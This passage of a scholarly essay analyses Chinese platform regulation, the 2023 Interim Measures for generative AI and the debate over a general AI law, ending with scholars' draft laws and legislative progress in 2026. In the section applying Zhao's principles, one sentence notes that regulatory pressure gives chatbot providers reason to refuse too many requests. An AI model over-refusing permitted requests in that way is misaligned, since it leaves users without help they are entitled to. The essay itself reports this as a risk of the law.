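Platforms also punish their users, and can do so for their own ends. When China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan in 2021, it found that the company had penalised merchants who refused to sell exclusively through it. In *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制*, Liu Quan (刘权) (2025) uses the case to show how a business that also regulates its market can abuse that position.

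Liu argues that platforms' power to punish users comes from rights that users give up and duties that the law imposes on platforms, not from delegation by the state. Liu therefore treats a penalty as a sanction for breaking the platform's rules, not merely as the enforcement of a contract. This allows principles from public law to apply: the penalty must fit the offence, the measure must be proportionate, and the user must get a minimum of due process. Courts should examine whether the penalty was fair in substance as well as procedure, without deferring too much to the platform.

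Zhao had cited Liu's earlier article, *网络平台的公共性及其实现* (2020), for its proposal to apply proportionality to platforms. Liu's later work moves closer to treating platforms like government agencies, whereas Zhao wrote in 2018 that the law could not demand as much of a platform as of a public body. The difference could matter in court. Kong points out that a user who challenges a deletion can in theory sue only for breach of contract and must prove the case, while an agency in an administrative lawsuit must prove that it acted lawfully.

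Regulators have begun to supervise the rules that platforms write. Under measures in force since 1 February 2026, a platform may not use its rules to force merchants to bear after-sales responsibilities (summarised in Mok 2026, *Measures for the Oversight of the Rules of Online Trading Platforms*). A merchant can at least read such a rule and object to it.

Users have much less chance against shadow banning, where a platform hides or limits their content without telling them. Zhang Lu (张璐), of the journalism school at Zhao's university, studied the practice on Chinese platforms in *中國語境下平台內容審查的權力及其界限* (2025), using text analysis, in-depth interviews and a questionnaire. Zhang found that existing laws are permissive toward shadow banning, and that platforms' power over content already poses a real risk to users' rights.

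The finding about the law is easier to establish, since anyone can check what the rules permit. Interviews and questionnaires can record what users experience and suspect, but they can't show how often platforms secretly restrict posts, because a user whose post attracts no readers can't easily tell a hidden restriction from a lack of interest. Zhang recommends clearer user agreements, controls on algorithms and more open procedures. Platforms would first have to tell users about restrictions, because users can reach WeChat's appeal form, for example, only through the notice that a post has been removed.

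## The 2023 generative AI rules and a general AI law

The Interim Measures of 2023 are China's first rules specifically for companies that run chatbots. Such a company supplies the system that writes the text, so it can't claim that it only carries other people's words as easily as a social media platform that checks what its users wrote. No known article, interview or official commentary by Zhao discusses the Measures, generative AI or a general AI law, so his views on all three are unknown.

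### What the Interim Measures require

The Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. The provider may be an individual or a company, including one that only sells access through a programming interface, which lets other businesses build the model into their own products. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have other bodies take technical measures against it. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

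The content rules first require services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from generating content that incites subversion or separatism, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination, starting with the choice of training data, and respect other people's reputation, privacy and health.

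A provider has the responsibilities of an online content producer. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop and remove it, correct the fault by retraining the model or similar steps, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user breaking the law through the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the violation to the authorities.

Some duties cover how the model is made. The data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources, the training must not infringe intellectual property, and the provider needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. If people label the data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work. Other duties protect users. A provider must state who its service is for, keep children from becoming dependent on it, collect no unnecessary personal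 information and run a complaints system with published deadlines.

Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors may ask any provider where its training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works, but must keep trade secrets confidential.

The Measures create few penalties of their own and refer first to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws provide no applicable penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

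### From the April draft to the July text

The internet regulator published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to *要点解析* (2023), the law firm Zhong Lun's bilingual guide to the draft. The regulator adopted the Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, according to the official order issuing them (2023). Six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry, agreed to the text, which came out in July.

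The short interval might suggest a consultation for show, but the text changed a great deal. Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) sets the two versions side by side. These are the main differences:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named in the scope clause | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
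| Quality of training data | Provider must guarantee it | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise society |
| Retraining after forbidden output | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Included fines and termination of service | Suspension is the most severe |

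In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Kawashima Fujio (川島富士雄) calls this a sudden turn from a draft that emphasized control to a text that gave more weight to innovation. PwC, in its August 2023 commentary on the Measures, similarly interprets the removal of the fines as a preference for guiding firms before punishing them.

The changes to accuracy and training data matter most in practice. The draft set a duty that no provider could have met, because no company can guarantee that billions of scraped sentences are true. The July text instead requires providers to make an effort. This tolerance does not extend to politically forbidden content, which a service "must not" generate. A provider may therefore comply with the Measures even if its chatbot gets a date wrong, but a single separatist slogan breaches them, however good the chatbot's filters are.

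### Zhao's principles applied to the Measures

Zhao's published principles can be applied to the Measures, but the results are inferences that he might reject.

Holding an AI provider responsible as a "producer" treats it as the author of text that somebody else requested. This resembles the carrier liability for ride-hailing platforms that Zhao criticised in 2018. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a driver makes decisions and can be sued. A model can't be sued, so if the provider isn't held responsible for an output, only the user can be.

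His objection is stronger where two companies are involved. In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, Qin Ruibiao (秦瑞标) (2024) argues that the Measures still rest on ideas from an earlier generation of AI, including the platform's primary responsibility for what happens on it. Large models are general-purpose, and developers now commonly rent them to other firms that build particular applications on them. A small firm that puts a rented model into a homework app is a provider under the Measures, and the company that rents it out seems to be one too. The small firm can filter what pupils see but may be unable to retrain the model. An integrated company, which builds the model and the app, can do both. Zhao's principle of organisational neutrality would count against a duty that only the integrated company can fully perform.

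The duty to act against users extends private review to conversations with a machine. Its wording includes "discovers", the word Kong and Yin found so troublesome in the Cybersecurity Law, and leaves equally unclear whether a company must search. Zhao's argument against checking everything seems stronger here than for public posts, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages without intending anyone else to read the questions. Providers have the same reason to refuse too many requests as platforms have to delete too many posts, and users may not be able to tell whether a subject is forbidden or the model lacks the information.

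The complaints system gives users some protection, but the Measures do not require a provider to give users reasons or hear their side before cutting them off. The due process that Zhao demanded of platforms in 2021 would presumably include both. He would not necessarily want lighter duties overall. In the same essay he asked dominant platforms to take more care over illegal acts by their users, which could justify asking more of the largest AI providers than of the homework app.

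The exemption for research may be compatible with Zhao's proposal to build ethical questions into research and design, though the two at first look like opposites. Duan Zhichao (段志超), Cai Kemeng (蔡克蒙) and Jin Jin (金今) (2023), in *平衡与发展*, welcome the exemption because it greatly reduces the burden on developers and reassures companies that want to use generative AI internally. Those are good reasons to exempt a laboratory from rules on public content, but they have little bearing on whether anyone should ask what a model is for before it is built.

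Two other sets of duties narrow the gap. Once a model serves the public, the rules on training data apply to work done before the launch. The AI ethics measures of March 2026 cover research and development that may create ethical risks, whether or not a public service follows. Under these measures, high-risk projects filed under the generative AI scheme are exempt from review by outside experts. Purely internal high-risk projects fall outside that scheme and can't use the exemption, so on paper some unreleased models face closer outside ethical scrutiny than released ones.

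Internal use is the larger gap in coverage. Suppose a bank buys a model to summarise loan applications for its staff. The Measures do not apply because the bank offers no generative service to the public, and the ethics measures may not apply either because it is not developing anything. Laws on personal information still protect the applicants. But if the summaries are slanted, the applicants bear most of the harm, even though they never use the system. Zhao and Xie's claim that technology carries values gives no reason to ignore the applicants just because the bank uses the model internally.

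The Measures also provide for regulation "by category and grade" and require the responsible departments to write the detailed rules. The text itself sets substantially stricter requirements only for services able to influence opinion or mobilise society, which need a security assessment and filing. Because that threshold is based on a service's power over the public, it does not separate a chatbot that suggests recipes from one that suggests doses of medicine.

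Zhao's work on risk assessment bears on how officials should choose the grades. Someone must decide whether political rumour, medical error or a child's emotional dependence is the worst harm, and in his view that preference is a matter for law. The Measures set no procedure for this and do not specify whom the departments must consult or what reasons they must publish.

Song supplies much of what is missing. Legislation would set a broad framework, agencies would write the detailed criteria, and a proper procedure would make those criteria rational and democratic. The criteria would list the factors and their weights. Regulators could use permits and bans for high risks and filing and disclosure for low ones, with self-regulation as the first resort. Song also warns that any set of indicators is limited and that regulators who concentrate on high risks tend to neglect low ones. Minor harms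 can add up when millions of people use the same service.

### Grades of risk or contexts of use

Song's scheme is a form of risk-based regulation, in which duties grow stricter as an activity's assessed risk rises. The best-known example for AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk categories. Chinese scholars disagree about how far a Chinese law should follow it.

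Zhao has also written about the risk-based approach to protecting personal information, in an article in the law journal *法学评论* titled *“基于风险”的个人信息保护？*, or "'Risk-based' protection of personal information?" The quotation marks and question mark suggest doubt, but the title alone doesn't show what he objects to or what he would prefer. Someone might hesitate to use the approach in this field because people's rights over their information would be much weaker if they depended on a company's own estimate of the danger. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must handle a person's request to see, correct or delete personal information however harmless the provider thinks its processing is.

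*人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), an article on the EU's AI Act, makes the most direct attack on the European model. It sees some sense in separating risks to product safety from risks to fundamental rights, but finds the four risk grades unscientific and rigid and the treatment of large models unsatisfactory. It traces these faults to the attempt to regulate all AI risks uniformly. It argues that China should instead regulate by context, aiming at whoever applies the AI or at the product that contains it. The state would regulate developers of AI systems over national security and major threats to public safety, and developers would otherwise regulate themselves. The article also proposes separate treatment for businesses and public authorities, and would leave most risks that arise in the market to tort law after the fact.

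The argument about context is strong for general-purpose models. The same model can write a birthday poem or a legal threat, so any single risk grade for it will be wrong much of the time. Zhao's downstream principle of regulating by use is consistent with this argument.

The reliance on tort law is harder to accept. Fu's doubts about using it alone apply here too, and AI also causes harms that are too small or too well hidden to sue over. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to learn that a model gave lower scores to everyone from their province, let alone prove it.

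Regulating by context still involves grading risks. A regulator that writes strict rules for hospitals and none for games has graded the two, but less openly than if it had published a list of high-risk uses. Such a list can go out of date, but small firms can read it, and critics can ask why it includes one use and not another.

Other critics of fixed categories rely less on the courts. Xu Wei (徐伟) and Zhang Limei (张丽梅) (2024), in *人工智能立法*, want a general law with specific parts, a clear safety minimum and rules that officials adjust to each context. They worry that industry will suffer if security decides every question. In *法律如何实现动态治理* (2025), Ji Weidong (季卫东) and Zhao Zerui (赵泽睿) extend the criticism beyond Europe. They argue that the EU relies on the state, the United States on the market and Japan on informal cooperation between government and business, and that all three use law as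 an instrument of static governance. They propose continuing communication among many parties instead.

That is close to the dialogue Zhao Peng hopes for between a technology and society, and it has the same weakness. A company about to launch a product needs to know what the rule is today, and constant adjustment makes that harder. It also favours those who can attend every meeting, which large AI companies can do more easily than their users.

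*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, rejects the list of risks as a starting point. It uses the two characters of 智能, the Chinese word for intelligence, to mean judgement (智) and capability (能), and traces many of the risks to a mismatch between them. It therefore argues that the law should match both to the task. This explains well why a fluent but unreliable system is more dangerous in a clinic than in a game. But a regulator would still need some way to measure judgement, which may be no easier than measuring risk.

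Wang Yi's (王怡) *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) proposes a dedicated AI law that combines grading with fit to context and makes public trust its central purpose. The combination is sensible, because a general law can set the duties every developer owes while narrower rules deal with medicine, schools or courts. Trust is a less certain guide, because people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Qi studied this gap between public feeling and expert estimates in 2009.

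### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of scholars have gone further and written complete draft laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the first, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second version followed. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the model law would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models (large general models that others build on) and require licences for high-risk activities.

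The rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, March 2024), also takes a risk-based approach and, according to Legal 500, would govern advanced systems more strictly. It would cover the development, provision and use of AI, a much wider scope than the Interim Measures' focus on services to the public. Anyone whose interests an AI product may significantly affect could ask the provider for an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human participation. Rights like these would benefit the bank's loan applicants.

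Other provisions of the draft favor developers, who could train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the original purpose, did not unreasonably harm the owner and carried a conspicuous note of the source. The draft also encourages insurance for AI products but does not require it. Zhao's 2018 proposal for ride-hailing relied on compulsory insurance, with good reason, since careless operators are the least likely to buy it voluntarily.

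Nothing links Zhao Peng to either draft. The seven named drafters of the 2024 text include Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a professor at his university, and Zhao Jingwu, the Beihang scholar, but not Zhao Peng. Working at the same university is not evidence that he and Zhang Linghan agree. He also did not take part in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium in which eight scholars, several of them drafters, discussed the need for an AI law. The symposium's editors observed that most scholars had come to favour faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules.

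### Where legislation stands in late 2026

The government has since made the same commitment without settling the disagreement. Legal 500 notes that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, promised to speed up work on an "AI Law", as IT Home (IT之家, 2026) reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*.

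Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, gave more detail on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes a plan for a "basic, comprehensive" law alongside legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important areas of application. The plan would combine a general law with rules for specific contexts, roughly as Wang Yi and Xu and Zhang Limei recommend, though the official did not say whether the general law would grade risks. Scholars are still competing to influence the general law, and Zhejiang University released its own draft in October.

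The legislature's Standing Committee met that week but passed no AI law. By 6 November it had passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and had ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Meanwhile, government departments have kept writing rules for one kind of service at a time. In April 2026 they issued provisional measures on AI companions, the chatbots built for emotionally intense conversation that Roeingh (2026) describes in *Love, Simulated*. Each new set of rules further entrenches regulation by context in practice and gives the drafters of a general law more existing duties to reconcile.
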